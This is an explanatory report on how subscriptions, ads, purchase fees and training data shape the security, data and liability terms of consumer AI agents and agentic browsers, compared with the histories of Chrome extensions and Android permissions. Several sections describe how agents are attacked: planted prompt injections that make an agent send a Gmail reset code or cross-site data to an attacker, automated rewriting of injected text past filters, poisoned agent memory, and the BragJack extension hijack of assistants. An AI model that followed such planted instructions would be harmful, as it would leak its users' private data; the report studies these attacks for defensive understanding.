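# How commercial incentives shape the security and data practices of consumer AI agents

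## How consumer AI agents work and how their makers earn money

A consumer AI agent is software that uses a language model to act on a person's behalf, such as by clicking, filling in forms, sending email or buying things. The model takes in text and produces more text, and it becomes an agent when a company connects it to tools that act on its output. Many of these agents work inside an agentic browser, a web browser or browser add-on that lets an agent read pages and act on them. Google has put such an agent in Chrome, OpenAI offers several through ChatGPT, and Anthropic and Perplexity have their own.

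An agent with access to its user's email, calendar and bank account can carry out tasks that a chatbot could only explain how to do. That access also makes mistakes and attacks more damaging, and it makes the data passing through the agent valuable to the company that runs it. Companies have to decide how tightly to restrict their agents, how much data to keep and who pays for errors while they compete for users and look for revenue. How far commercial pressure explains those decisions is an open question. Some weaknesses would exist even without pressure to release products quickly, because nobody yet knows how to remove them, and many users want an agent that completes tasks without interrupting them.

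### One task: booking a trip

A user with a wedding invitation in their email might ask an agent to book a hotel nearby. Google's help page *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* describes how this works in Chrome, where the company's Gemini model can operate web pages. The user types the request, Gemini drafts a plan, and the user checks the plan and clicks to start.

The agent may already have something to read by then. According to Google's *Use Gemini in Chrome*, a user opts in once, at first use. After that, whenever the user opens Gemini, it receives the page in the current tab by default. The user can add up to ten other open tabs. A connector, which gives an agent access to another service, lets it look up the invitation in Gmail.

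Then the agent has to interpret hotel websites. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026), a paper on securing agentic browsers, describes two methods, which some agents combine. In one, ordinary code around the model numbers each button and field in the page's underlying structure and passes the result to the model as text. The model then returns the number of the item to click. In the other, the model gets an image of the page and works out the screen coordinates to click. The text method can pick up material that a person wouldn't see on the screen, which matters a good deal for attacks.

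In the user's own Chrome, Gemini can reach every site the user can, including those where the user is signed in. With permission, it can also sign in through Google's password manager, which does not show it the password. Gemini chooses which sites to visit and may give them the user's personal information. Google "aims" to have Gemini ask for the user's approval before it submits a form or sends a message, and Gemini may hand the payment step back to the user. The user is still responsible for whatever Gemini does, "including mistakes and unexpected results like purchases."

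OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes a browser that runs on a separate computer, without the user's own tabs, history, cookies or saved passwords. The user signs in to a site through a form that the model cannot see, and the sign-in lasts into later tasks until it expires. A malicious page can therefore reach only the accounts the user has signed in to in that browser. OpenAI has been loosening these limits. As recently as July 2026, it told users to keep the cloud browser to public websites that needed no sign-in or payment. It also offers an add-on that works in the user's regular Chrome, on sites where the user is already signed in.

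A consumer agent sends a fair amount of data to its maker's servers. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* lists page content, web addresses and, when the agent uses a remote browser, screen captures and the cookies that keep the user signed in. While a setting called Keep activity is on, Google stores information from the sites visited, trains its models on the stored activity and has people review some of it. It deletes the activity after 18 months unless the user picks another period, but keeps reviewed chats for up to three years even if the user deletes the originals. With the setting off, Google keeps chats for 72 hours and does not train on them unless the user sends feedback, but the remote browser and the Gmail connector stop working. There may be a decent technical reason for this, since an agent that works for hours has to store its notes somewhere, but users who want these features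 still have to accept the data terms.

The makers of browser assistants partly choose how much data leaves the browser. *Big Help or Big Brother?* (2025), a UC Davis study by Yash Vekaria and colleagues, examined nine assistants that read web pages and answer questions about them. Some sent the full contents of a page to their makers, including medical history, and one, Merlin, sent a social security number that the researchers had typed into a tax form. Perplexity's assistant had its own server fetch a new copy of the page, so the server never received the version shown to the signed-in user.

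### Prompt injection and the same-origin policy

Prompt injection is text planted in a page, email or file that an agent mistakes for an instruction from its user. It works because the model receives both the user's request and the hotel's web page as text, with no dependable marker of which is which. *ChatGPT agent*, an OpenAI help page for a product the company has since retired, gives an example similar to the wedding trip, in which an agent looking for a restaurant encounters a malicious comment, fetches a password reset code from the user's Gmail and sends it to a hostile site.

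Developers train models to give the user's instructions priority, and they add filters that look for text planted by attackers. These defenses make attacks succeed less often but don't stop all of them. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counted four research teams that broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. Attackers can also automate the search for wording that works. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) adapted a method in which one language model keeps rewriting the planted text to get it past another model. A good score against a fixed list of old attacks therefore probably overstates an agent's security.

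Since 1995, browsers have had a same-origin policy, which stops one website from reading another site's data. An origin is the combination of protocol, domain name and port that a page comes from. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) gives the example of a person who has a malicious site open in one tab and a bank in another. The malicious site can neither read nor change the bank's page, even if it embeds that page inside its own.

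The same-origin policy restricts code in web pages but not the user, who can read a number in one tab and type it into another. An agent with broad access can do the same. Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven agentic browsers in early 2026. On OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, a hostile page got the agent to copy content from another site embedded in the page and send it to the attacker. They found the conditions for the same theft in Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet, but did not carry out a full attack on those products. The attack they demonstrated requires a sensitive site that allows other sites to embed it, and many do not, but a hostile advertisement embedded in an honest page could also attack that page. The browser used to enforce the policy every time, but they conclude that where an agent reads across sites, the policy is only as strong as the agent's resistance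 to prompt injection.

An agent's memory stores information from earlier activity for use in later tasks, so text planted on a web page can cause harm after the agent has left the page. Roesner told the University of Washington's news office that some agents mixed information from different sites, probably because they were compressing their memories. A planted sentence that the agent would have rejected while reading the page may therefore reappear a week later with no indication of where it came from.

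Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends extending the same-origin policy to the agents themselves. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, discusses a blunter rule. A cautious developer should deny an agent at least one of three things, which are access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside, because theft of the data becomes much more likely when an agent has all three. But an agent needs all three to book the hotel, since it has to read the invitation in the inbox, visit strangers' web pages and submit a form with the guest's name. The strongest protection on offer would therefore remove the product, or at least the part people would pay for. This is the best reason to doubt that greed or haste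 alone explains the weak security. Roesner says both that competitive pressure drives the releases and that how to make these browsers safe is still an open question.

### Where the money comes from

Subscriptions are the simplest source of income. Google allows 20 automated browsing tasks a day on its AI Pro plan and 200 on AI Ultra, and OpenAI leaves the cloud browser out of its free and cheapest plans. Subscribers pay to get errands done, so makers have an incentive to build agents that have wide access to accounts, remember well and rarely interrupt the user. Subscriptions give makers no particular reason to pass data to anyone else.

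Advertisers pay to reach people who are about to buy, and an agent planning a trip knows the dates, the budget and the travel companions. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that figure from OpenAI's finance chief after Cyber Monday. It extrapolates from a short, busy period to a full year, and the rate before the holidays was $2 billion. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) says advertising supports a free tier for people who would not pay. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* gives a plainer motive, to help cover the cost of running AI. Advertising also gives companies a reason to have agents read widely and keep a history. Perplexity's chief executive gave ad targeting as one reason to build a browser, according to *Perplexity's Comet browser raises privacy questions over data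 collection* (2025). Google does not use Gemini chats to show ads, but if a user adds a product to the Google shopping basket from Gemini, the order data goes to Google Wallet and can be used for ads, depending on the user's settings.

A purchase fee is a commission that the seller pays to the agent's maker. If a hotel site paid 5% on a $600 booking, the maker would earn $30 if the booking went through and nothing if the user compared hotels without booking. Fees therefore give the maker a reason to store payment details and shorten checkout, because users may abandon the purchase at any confirmation prompt. They also give the maker a reason to favor hotels that pay fees.

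A record of an agent attempting a real task, including the clicks, the screens and the user's corrections, is useful for building the next model, though it earns nothing directly. This gives companies a reason to keep data for a long time and to leave collection on by default. Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* reports that OpenAI left training on by default for individual consumers and off for business customers. The charity thinks it should be off by default for everyone. OpenAI's help page for its retired agent was inconsistent about the default. In one place it said screenshots could be used to improve the models "unless you have opted out", and in another only "if you've opted in".

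A company can also profit from making its product the default, the browser or assistant that opens when a person has chosen nothing else. The money comes later, from the searches, ads and subscriptions that start there. According to All Things How's *AI ChatGPT Guide*, setup in ChatGPT Atlas invited new users to import passwords and history and to make Atlas their default browser. Ross Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), an essay that applied economics to computer security, explains that when customers find it hard to switch, the seller who gets them first can keep them profitably, and rivals try to make switching easier. An agent that has learned someone's habits and holds links to their accounts is hard to leave. Google makes switching to its own assistant easier by letting people import their chats and memories from other companies' assistants.

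### What defaults do

A default is the setting that applies when the user changes nothing. An opt-out practice is on until the user refuses it, and an opt-in practice is off until the user agrees. If a product has 100 million users and only 5% ever change a certain setting, the company gets data from at least 95 million people under opt-out and at most 5 million under opt-in, even if the switch and the wording of the privacy policy are the same. People leave settings alone because they don't know about them, find changing them too much effort, or take the default for a recommendation.

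Defaults also govern permissions, which let software read a kind of data or take a kind of action. OpenAI's cloud browser asks by default before it opens a new website. The user can switch to "Always allow", which OpenAI labels as not recommended. Stricter defaults are not always safer, because people who see too many prompts stop reading them. The Frontier Model Forum worries that prompts users passively click through create only the illusion of oversight. Outsiders can't tell whether a company removed a prompt to increase sales or because it noticed that nobody reads it.

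### Why a maker might release too early

Anderson's argument starts with disputed cash machine withdrawals. In the United States, the bank had to prove the customer wrong, but in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was nearly impossible. Banks in those three countries grew careless and fraud became widespread, while American banks suffered much less fraud and spent less on security. In general, Anderson expects trouble wherever the party able to protect a system is not the one that suffers when it fails.

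Buyers cannot easily correct this, for a reason Anderson takes from the economist George Akerlof. If a market has 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones, or "lemons", worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which is which, buyers will offer the average, $2,000. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so only lemons remain and the price drops to $1,000. Similarly, someone comparing two agents can see which one books a hotel faster but not which one better resists planted text, so the maker of the safer agent struggles to charge more for it. The analogy is a little loose, because Akerlof's sellers know what they are selling, while agent makers only partly know how their products will hold up. A maker that is unsure can hardly offer a convincing guarantee.

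Some losses fall on people who never chose the product, which economists call an externality. For example, an agent that leaks a user's inbox exposes everyone who ever wrote to that user. The Frontier Model Forum divides responsibility among developers, deployers, tool providers, merchants and users. This is reasonable engineering advice, but *Economics of Information Security* (2005) names diffuse liability as one reason the internet is insecure.

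The last factor is speed. Anderson regards the attitude of "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" as perfectly rational in markets where early entrants gain users and keep them.

An invented example puts these together. A maker can release an agent now or spend some months on its security. Waiting costs the maker $30 million in lost business and cuts users' expected losses from $100 million to $20 million. Counting everyone's money, waiting is worth it, since $30 million buys an $80 million reduction. But suppose the maker bears only 10% of the losses and users bear the rest. Then waiting saves the maker $8 million and costs it $30 million, and it releases now. In general,

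delay pays for the maker when (its share of losses) × (losses avoided) > (cost of delay),

and here that means a share above 30/80, or 37.5%.

The same example illustrates Akerlof's problem. If there are 10 million users, a surcharge of $2.20 each for the safer agent would cover the maker's $22 million shortfall, and each user would avoid $7.20 in expected losses. Both sides would gain from this deal, but it doesn't happen because users can't tell whether the agent really is safer.

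The example's conclusion depends on the assumption that waiting would greatly reduce losses. If nobody knows how to stop prompt injection and the extra months would cut losses only from $100 million to $90 million, even a maker that bore all the losses would release now, so incentives would not explain the early release. The maker's $30 million cost of delay is also an imprecise measure of the cost to society. Part of it is probably business that goes to a rival, which hurts the maker without making society poorer, while users who wait go without a product they want. An early release with known flaws is therefore weak evidence about a maker's motives, much weaker than a failure to apply a cheap fix that already exists.

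### What pushes the other way

Damage to its reputation makes a maker bear more of the losses its agent causes, but only when people can trace a loss to the agent. Published attacks help because they show people, after the fact, how secure an agent is. Perplexity has given Comet a panel for reviewing privacy settings and presents it as part of a "privacy by default" approach, according to Digital Watch's *Comet browser update puts privacy in users’ hands*.

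Business customers have more leverage because they employ people to read the terms. OpenAI kept its now-retired agent off in enterprise workspaces until the customer's administrator enabled it. A feature that records what a person does in chosen apps also stayed off until both the administrator and the employee agreed, according to Collab365's *OpenAI gives Enterprise admins control over ChatGPT screen context capture* (2026). Consumers have no administrator, but these protections show that a maker can build cautious defaults when a buyer insists.

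That recording feature was also unavailable in the European Economic Area, Britain and Switzerland. Privacy law seems the most likely reason, though an unfinished rollout could also explain it. Regulators can change a maker's financial incentives by adding fines or by shifting the burden of proof, as American rules did for the banks.

A platform owner controls an operating system, browser or store that other firms use to run or distribute their software, and it can refuse to carry a careless product. Vekaria found no strict vetting of assistants in the extension stores and suggested that the stores add privacy labels. Google has mixed motives as a platform owner because it owns Chrome and also sells an agent that runs in it. Websites have less power, but any of them can block OpenAI's cloud browser.

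Some rivals market their assistants as using less personal data. Proton, which offers a competing assistant called Lumo, publishes a list of what Gemini stores. According to Mozilla's *Smart Window Privacy Notice*, a model on the user's device decides whether a query is a search or a chat, and the assistant uses only page titles and addresses when it searches browsing history. Such limits can make an assistant less useful, however. In the University of Washington tests, Firefox's AI Mode was the least risky browser but also had the most limited abilities.

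### Security defaults, data terms and liability terms

Outsiders can check how these pressures affect an agent by looking at its security defaults, data terms and liability terms. Security defaults determine what the agent may read and do before the user changes any settings, including whether it starts out signed in, which sites it can open, and when it stops to ask. Data terms cover what the maker collects, how long it keeps it, and whether training and advertising are opt-in or opt-out. Liability terms determine who pays when the agent books the wrong hotel or empties an account. A liability cap, which limits what the company must pay a user, is one way a maker's share ends up nearer 10% than 37.5%. A maker can protect users in one of these areas but not in another. For example, Google may hand the payment step back to the user, which is a cautious default, but the same help page makes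 the user responsible for any purchase that goes through anyway.

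## Browser extensions: broad access and the sale of browsing data

A browser extension is a small program that adds a feature to a web browser, such as ad blocking or coupon search. Long before AI agents, extensions let outside companies read the pages a person opened while signed in to email or a bank. Some of those companies made money from that access, and Google took years to restrict them.

### Permission for every site

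Google opened a gallery of Chrome extensions in December 2009 and the Chrome Web Store a year later. Each extension lists the permissions it requests in a file called a manifest. For one of the broadest, Chrome warns that the extension can "read and change all your data on all websites". Chrome showed this warning once, at installation, and users had to accept it to get the extension. Android phones handled app permissions in much the same way at the time. An extension with this permission can run its own code inside almost any page, see what the page contains and what the user types, and change what the user sees. The same-origin policy gives little protection here, because Chrome lets the extension into both the bank's page and the shop's page.

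Ad blockers and password managers have a sound technical reason to request such a broad permission, since they can't know in advance which sites their users will visit. But Chrome had no way to grant access for one purpose only, so an extension that could read a page to remove its ads could also copy the page to a server.

Chrome checks for new versions of extensions every few hours and installs them without asking the user. This closes security holes quickly, but it also lets a developer change what an extension does after the user has agreed to it. Chrome asks again only when an update requires additional permissions that carry a warning, and an extension that already has access to every site rarely needs any. In the early extension gallery, Google's staff manually reviewed only the extensions that contained native code or accessed files on the user's computer, and left the rest to an automated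 process.

### How a free extension makes money

Browsing histories are easy to collect and sell. An extension can record the address of each page as it loads and send it to the extension's developer, along with the time and an identifier for the browser. The developer then sells the combined records to advertisers, investors and market researchers, who might want to know how many people leave one shop's checkout for another's. Each person's history is worth very little, so the business needs millions of users.

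Affiliate codes can bring in more per user. Many shops pay a commission to whoever sends them a buyer. They identify the sender by a code in the link, which the buyer's browser stores in a cookie. The commission usually goes to the owner of the last code stored before checkout, a rule called last-click attribution. For example, if a buyer follows a reviewer's link to $200 headphones and the shop pays 5%, the reviewer earns $10 from the sale. But if an extension inserts its own code at checkout, the extension's owner gets the $10 instead. The buyer pays the same price either way, so they have no reason to notice.

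A developer can also sell the extension itself. Amit Agarwal, a technology blogger, wrote a Chrome extension for the news reader Feedly in about an hour and sold it for a four-figure sum. It had more than 30,000 users, so the buyer paid at most about 33 cents per user. The new owner released an update that put ads in the pages those users visited, and Google removed the extension in January 2014.

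The buyer would have needed far more than an hour's programming to build the same audience from nothing. Each new user has to find an extension, trust it and click past a warning about access to all their data on all websites. An established extension already has the users, good reviews and permission, and its next update reaches everyone within a day or so. Broad access makes an extension worth more to buyers who intend to misuse it. A hobbyist who earns nothing from a popular tool has little reason to refuse such a buyer, and users seldom learn that the owner has changed.

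### Avast and Jumpshot

Avast, a Czech maker of antivirus software, offered free extensions that were supposed to warn people about dangerous sites and block tracking cookies. From 2014 to January 2020, it passed browsing data from its extensions and antivirus programs to a subsidiary called Jumpshot, which sold it. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, announced a case against the companies in February 2024. Its complaint, *In the Matter of Avast Limited*, alleges that Jumpshot had more than 100 customers and took in tens of millions of dollars. Jumpshot advertised data on more than 100 million people, so the alleged revenue works out at less than a dollar per person over six years.

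Many of the data feeds listed every page a person visited, with the exact time, device type, city and a persistent browser identifier. Avast ran the data through software meant to remove identifying information, but the FTC alleged that this was not enough to make people anonymous. According to The Record's *FTC hits Avast with $16.5 million fine*, a sample of 100 entries included directions between two places on Google Maps and a dating-site link with a member's ID. One customer, the advertising group Omnicom, agreed to pay about $2 million a year for data on every click made by half of Jumpshot's users in six countries. Its contract allowed it to match those users to data brokers' records.

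A security extension has to compare web addresses with known threats, which explains at least some of the data collection. It doesn't explain why Avast sold browsing data, or why Jumpshot deleted nothing in six years and accumulated more than eight petabytes of it. A shortage of other income is not a convincing explanation either, since the FTC alleged that Avast also sold the browsing histories of paying customers, including people who had bought a version that promised to remove ads.

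Users had little chance to object. They could install the extension from the store's search results without seeing a link to the privacy policy or any mention of the sale of data. The policy itself did not mention the sale until October 2018. Only the desktop antivirus program showed a notice during installation. The mobile app shared data with third parties by default, and users had to find the setting to turn this off.

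Since April 2016, Google's Chrome Web Store had prohibited extensions from collecting browsing activity except for a feature that they prominently described to the user. In December 2019, Google banned the Avast extensions for breaking this rule, according to the FTC's complaint. They had stayed in the store for more than three and a half years after the rule took effect. Mozilla temporarily removed them from its Firefox site that month, and Senator Ron Wyden began asking Avast questions, as MediaPost reported. Avast announced Jumpshot's closure on January 30, 2020. The FTC says it had already demanded information from the company by then. Avast told The Record that it had closed Jumpshot voluntarily and that it disagreed with the FTC's allegations and account of the facts.

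The FTC's final order, part of a settlement that Avast dates to June 26, 2024, required the company to pay $16.5 million, stop selling browsing data for advertising, and delete the browsing data Jumpshot had received, along with any products or algorithms built on it. The payment was smaller than Jumpshot's gross revenue and came four years after the business closed. The FTC later sent nearly $15.3 million to 103,152 people, or about $148 each. All of them had bought antivirus software and filed a claim, so people who had used only the free extension got nothing.

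### Honey

Honey is a free extension that tries coupon codes at checkout and earns commissions from shops. PayPal bought it in 2020 for $4 billion. In December 2024, New Zealand video creator MegaLag accused Honey of taking commissions that belonged to the people who had referred the buyers, according to The Recorder (2026). Creators sued within days. They alleged that Honey replaced their affiliate codes with PayPal's during checkout (Hello Partner, *PayPal Wins Dismissal of Influencer Lawsuit Over Honey's Alleged Cookie Stuffing*, 2025).

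Affiliate networks, the firms that connect shops with the people who promote them, require extensions to "stand down" when someone else's affiliate code is already in place. The creators now allege that Honey obeyed this rule when a user looked like a tester and ignored it for ordinary shoppers. PPC Land's *Honey loses 7,000 merchants as judge lets creator lawsuit proceed* (2026), which draws heavily on MegaLag's videos, lists the signals, which included the account's age, the number of cashback points and whether the browser had ever visited an affiliate network's website. The company kept these criteria on its servers and could change them without releasing an update, so reading the extension's code alone would not have shown how it behaved on a given day.

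PayPal replied in January 2026 that the code predated its purchase of Honey and appeared to affect less than 0.1% of traffic. It said it had only recently learned of the code and had then switched it off. PayPal also said Honey supports billions of shopping trips a year, and 0.1% of that would be at least a million trips. MegaLag disputes PayPal's account. He had asked the company about the mechanism on December 18, 2025, and received a letter from its lawyers calling his reporting defamatory. The code ran until January 13.

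The networks looked into Honey themselves and reached conclusions similar to those of MegaLag, who has built an audience on this story. Rakuten expelled Honey on January 12, 2026, Impact.com suspended its account that week after finding it out of compliance, and Awin confirmed breaches of its policies soon after. The creators' complaint refers to internal emails in which Rakuten raised violations as early as July 2020, more than five years before it expelled Honey. Rakuten was still earning money from Honey's sales when it raised them. It had readmitted Honey by May 2026, after Honey adopted software that signals when an extension should stand down.

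The courts have not decided whether PayPal acted unlawfully. Judge Beth Labson Freeman dismissed the creators' case in November 2025 because they had not shown that their contracts with merchants entitled them to the commissions (Bloomberg Government, *PayPal's Honey Sheds Influencers' Affiliate Link Hijacking Suit*, 2025). After the creators supplied the contract terms, she let the case proceed in June 2026 (Mealey's, *Judge Refuses To Dismiss Class Suit Accusing PayPal Of 'Stealing' Commissions*, 2026). The Performance Marketing Association, a trade group, expects a trial in late 2027.

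If the allegations are true, most of the losses fell on creators, many of whom had presumably never installed Honey. Companies don't normally lose customers over this kind of externality. Yet Honey's Chrome users fell from more than 20 million to 14 million by July 2025, well before any court or network had acted. Bad publicity can therefore hurt a company even when its own users are not the main victims, though in this case it took a popular video, released years after PayPal bought Honey.

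### Extensions that collected chatbot conversations

In December 2025 the security firm Koi found eight browser extensions that were copying people's conversations with AI chatbots. The largest, Urban VPN Proxy, offered a free VPN, which hides a user's internet address. It had 6 million users on Chrome and 1.3 million on Microsoft Edge, and the eight together had more than 8 million, according to The Decoder's *Security researchers catch "privacy" browser extensions siphoning AI chats*. The extensions copied prompts and answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and five other chatbots, whether or not the VPN was on, and people had told those chatbots about medical, financial and workplace matters, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Urban VPN Proxy Accused of Harvesting AI Chat Conversations*.

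The extensions began collecting AI conversations with an automatic update. CyberInsider's *Free VPN Chrome extensions with 8 million downloads log AI chats* reports that people who had installed them before July 2025 never got a chance to consent, and that nobody could turn off the collection while keeping the VPN. According to The Hacker News' *Featured Chrome Browser Extension* (2025), Urban VPN disclosed in its privacy policy of June 25, 2025 that it gathered the conversations to improve safe browsing and for marketing analytics. Malwarebytes' *Chrome extension slurps up AI chats after users installed it for privacy* (2025) adds that the conversations went to a data broker, and calls the practice "technically disclosed" but far outside what users expected. Urban VPN had not answered CyberInsider's request for comment.

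Goodin (2025) reported in *Browser extensions with 8 million users collect extended AI conversations* that the stores had given seven of the eight extensions "Featured" badges, and that all eight were still available in Google's and Microsoft's stores on the night of December 16. The badges signal that an extension meets a store's quality standards, so they may have made matters worse by reassuring people who would otherwise have hesitated.

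Other extensions take such data without disclosing it. Security Boulevard's *Widely Used Malicious Extensions Steal ChatGPT, DeepSeek Conversations* (2025) covered one such case that month. Seetharam et al. (2025), in *Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions*, assembled 5,551 AI-themed extensions to study how criminals pose as makers of AI tools to steal data or redirect traffic. LayerX, which sells protection against risky extensions, examined more than a million company devices and found that AI extensions were three times as likely as others to access cookies, according to Security Boulevard's *Over Permissive and Proliferating, AI-Driven Browser Extensions Create Security Blindspots* (2026). Cookies can keep a person signed in, so an extension that can read them may be able to get into the person's account. However, some AI extensions have legitimate reasons to read cookies, and LayerX has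 an interest in making the numbers sound alarming.

### What Google changed, and how long it took

In December 2013, four years after opening its Chrome extension gallery, Google began requiring each extension to have a single, narrow purpose. Existing extensions had until June 2014 to comply. The rule worked against products that bundled a useful feature with unrelated advertising, but reviewers have to judge what counts as one purpose. A company can, for example, describe collecting users' chats as part of a "safe browsing" feature.

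In October 2018, almost nine years after Chrome's extension gallery opened, Chrome began letting users restrict an extension to particular sites, or to pages where they clicked its icon. This would have addressed much of the problem if it had been the default. But an extension that requested access to every site at installation still got it unless the user changed the setting.

Google announced Manifest V3, a new set of technical rules for extensions, that same month. Chrome first supported it in January 2021. Google planned to stop running older extensions in January 2023, but postponed the change after developers complained and completed it in mid-2025, nearly seven years after the announcement. Some of the delay was probably unavoidable, because developers had to rewrite many thousands of extensions and Google had to add missing features that they needed.

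Manifest V3 bans extensions from downloading new code after installation, so reviewers can read all the code that will run. It also changes how ad blockers work. Previously, Chrome sent an ad blocker each request a page made, such as for an image or script, and waited for the blocker to allow or block it. Under Manifest V3, the ad blocker gives Chrome a list of rules in advance, and Chrome applies them. Google argued that this was faster and more private because blockers no longer needed access to everything their users loaded.

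Critics, including the developer of the ad blocker uBlock Origin, objected that Google earns most of its money from advertising and was weakening the software that removes ads. A fixed list with a maximum length is less flexible than a program that can judge each request. The privacy argument for the change is also incomplete, because extensions can still watch requests without blocking them and, with the right permission, read whole pages. By December 2025 Chrome no longer ran older extensions for ordinary users, so Urban VPN Proxy was collecting chats there under Manifest V3's new rules.

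That doesn't prove that Google acted to protect its ads. Apple, which mostly sells devices, added a similar system of rule lists to Safari in 2015. Google also raised the limits on rules after complaints, and ad blockers rewritten for Manifest V3 still remove most ads. But Mozilla adopted much of Manifest V3 for Firefox while keeping the old blocking method, so a browser maker could have the security improvements without this restriction. Google's advertising business gave it a reason not to look hard for that compromise, but speed and privacy may have been reason enough for the restriction.

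Google changed its store's rules on commissions faster. In 2025, within a year of MegaLag's first video, it barred extensions from claiming commissions without giving the user some benefit. Honey responded by offering cashback at nearly all its partner shops, often between 0.1% and 1%, according to PPC Land, which again relied on MegaLag. At those rates, a user buying the $200 headphones would get between 20 cents and $2 of a $10 commission.

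### BragJack and the comparison with agents

In September 2026 the security firm Forever Security published BragJack, a demonstration that a single malicious extension could take over the AI assistants in Chrome, Perplexity's Comet, Microsoft Edge, Opera Neon and Anthropic's Claude for Chrome. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants* (2026) explains the weakness they shared. Each assistant has a browser component that can do things like read the screen or open files, and this component accepts commands from one trusted web page run by the assistant's maker. Extensions can change web pages, so the researchers' extension could change the trusted page and send the assistant commands as if they came from the maker.

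It needed only two common permissions, one to change web pages and one to use declarativeNetRequest. Manifest V3 introduced declarativeNetRequest for ad blockers as a safer replacement for their old tool.

In Chrome, the extension could read files and switch on the camera and microphone, but it couldn't direct the agent. It could direct the agent in the other four products, and in Comet it could also read files and browsing history. *Security Check-in Quick Hits* (Trent, 2026) mentions a demonstration in which the agent summarized a user's emails and sent them to the attacker. These were all research findings, not real attacks. They require a malicious extension to be in the browser already, but an update can make an extension malicious years after the user installed it.

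BragJack differs from prompt injection because the instructions came through a channel that the maker had chosen to trust. Companies could therefore fix it like any other bug, and the fact that prompt injection remains unsolved does not excuse it. Google fixed the Chrome version in January 2026, after the researchers found it, and Microsoft fixed Edge in July. Haste is one plausible explanation for the flaw. Another is that the makers copied a design whose weakness nobody had noticed, since all five products use the same underlying browser technology. The makers paid the researchers a total of $20,500 in rewards, from $600 for Claude for Chrome to $7,000 each for Chrome and Comet.

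Agents get and keep access much as extensions do. A person agrees once, often to get one useful feature, and the software can then read far more than that feature needs. Its maker can later change what happens to the data through an update or a new privacy policy. In the terms Trail of Bits uses for agentic browsers, both move data between "trust zones" when they send it from a signed-in site to a company's servers, where the user loses control of it.

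Jumpshot, however, earned less than a dollar per person in six years, while an agent's maker can earn more than that from one month's subscription. With more to lose, the maker has less reason to sell its users' histories to a broker and more reason to keep them for its own advertising or training. Size and reputation alone are not reliable safeguards, since Avast was an established security company and PayPal is well known.

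An extension with an honest owner mostly works as written, so the main danger is a dishonest or careless owner. Prompt injection can make an agent do harm even when its owner is honest and careful, so the history of extensions probably understates this risk for agents.

Outsiders also have a harder time catching a misbehaving agent than a misbehaving extension. Researchers could examine the copy of Urban VPN Proxy that ran on users' computers and see what it sent. Much of an agent runs on its maker's servers, so researchers can see what data reaches those servers but not what the company does with it afterward.

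## Mobile app permissions: from install screens to tracking prompts

Outside developers write most phone apps, many apps need personal data to work, and some developers take more than their apps need. Google was slow to fix the same problem in Chrome. On phones, Google and Apple both relied on asking users for permission. Researchers have measured how people respond to these requests. Both companies have since redesigned them, and Apple's redesign was very costly for other firms.

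### Android's list at installation

Early Android apps declared the permissions they required in a manifest, as Chrome extensions do. Android 2.2, released in 2010, had 134 permissions, including ones for reading contacts, sending text messages and finding the phone's location. Users saw an app's list on the last screen before installation and had to accept every permission or cancel the installation.

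Most free apps made their money from ads. To show them, a developer added an ad library, which was ready-made code from an advertising company. The library ran inside the app, and Android gave permissions to the app as a whole, so the app had to request whatever the library needed. The library could also use any permission the app had requested for its own features.

*AdSplit* (Shekhar, Dietz and Wallach, 2012) explains why developers went along with this. Advertisers may pay developers more for information that helps them target ads. Location was optional in Google's own ad library, AdMob, so developers who requested it for ads chose to do so. Among about 10,000 free apps, 26% of those that requested approximate location needed it only for advertising. *AdDroid* (Pearce, Felt and colleagues, 2012) examined 964 apps and found that 46% of those with ads requested at least one permission solely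 for the ads.

The libraries also became able to use more permissions. *Longitudinal Analysis of Android Ad Library Permissions* (Book, Pridgen and Wallach, 2013) identified 68 ad libraries in 114,000 free apps and dated each version by the earliest app that contained it. For most permissions, the share of libraries able to use them rose over several years. The average library could use 3.3 permissions, and some versions of one, MobClix, could use 15, including the camera and contacts. But the largest libraries did not use the permissions classed as dangerous in the study, and AdMob dropped its code for reading location in mid-2012. The study shows only what the libraries could do, because it did not check whether apps ever ran the code.

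### Apps that requested permissions they never used

Some apps requested permissions that even their ads didn't need. In *Android Permissions Demystified*, Felt, Chin and colleagues (2011) set out to count these apps, but Google's documentation listed the required permissions for only 78 of the commands that apps can send to Android. They modified Android to record every permission check, ran automated tests on it, and found the requirements for 1,259 commands. Their tool, Stowaway, compared the permissions an app requested with those required by the commands in its code.

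"Android Permissions Demystified" (2011) used an analysis tool called Stowaway to test 940 Android apps and found that about a third were overprivileged, meaning they requested at least one permission they didn't need. A manual check of a sample of 40 apps found that 3 of Stowaway's 42 warnings were wrong. Of the overprivileged apps, 56% had one unnecessary permission, and 94% had four or fewer.

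Many of the unnecessary requests were mistakes. Of the apps that requested the camera permission unnecessarily, 81% took pictures by opening the phone's own camera app, which does not require the permission. Other developers copied bad advice from message boards or forgot to remove a permission they had used for testing. Felt and colleagues concluded that developers were mostly trying to request the minimum, which is evidence against greed as a general explanation. They did find one incentive to request too many permissions. Android would not update an app automatically if the new version requested more permissions, so a developer could avoid this by requesting extra ones at the start.

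But the study provides little evidence about advertising, because Stowaway treated a permission as necessary if any code in the app used it, including the ad library. A flashlight app that read the user's location for advertisers would not have been flagged. The evidence of commercial pressure is in studies of ad libraries, which examined permissions that apps used but their users didn't need.

### How many people read the list

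*Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) tested whether the installation screen worked as a warning. The researchers surveyed 308 Android users, recruited through ads inside apps, and observed another 25 in person. Those 25 met the researchers in a coffee shop, thinking they were there to discuss how they chose apps. They installed a coupon app on their own phones while describing what they were looking at.

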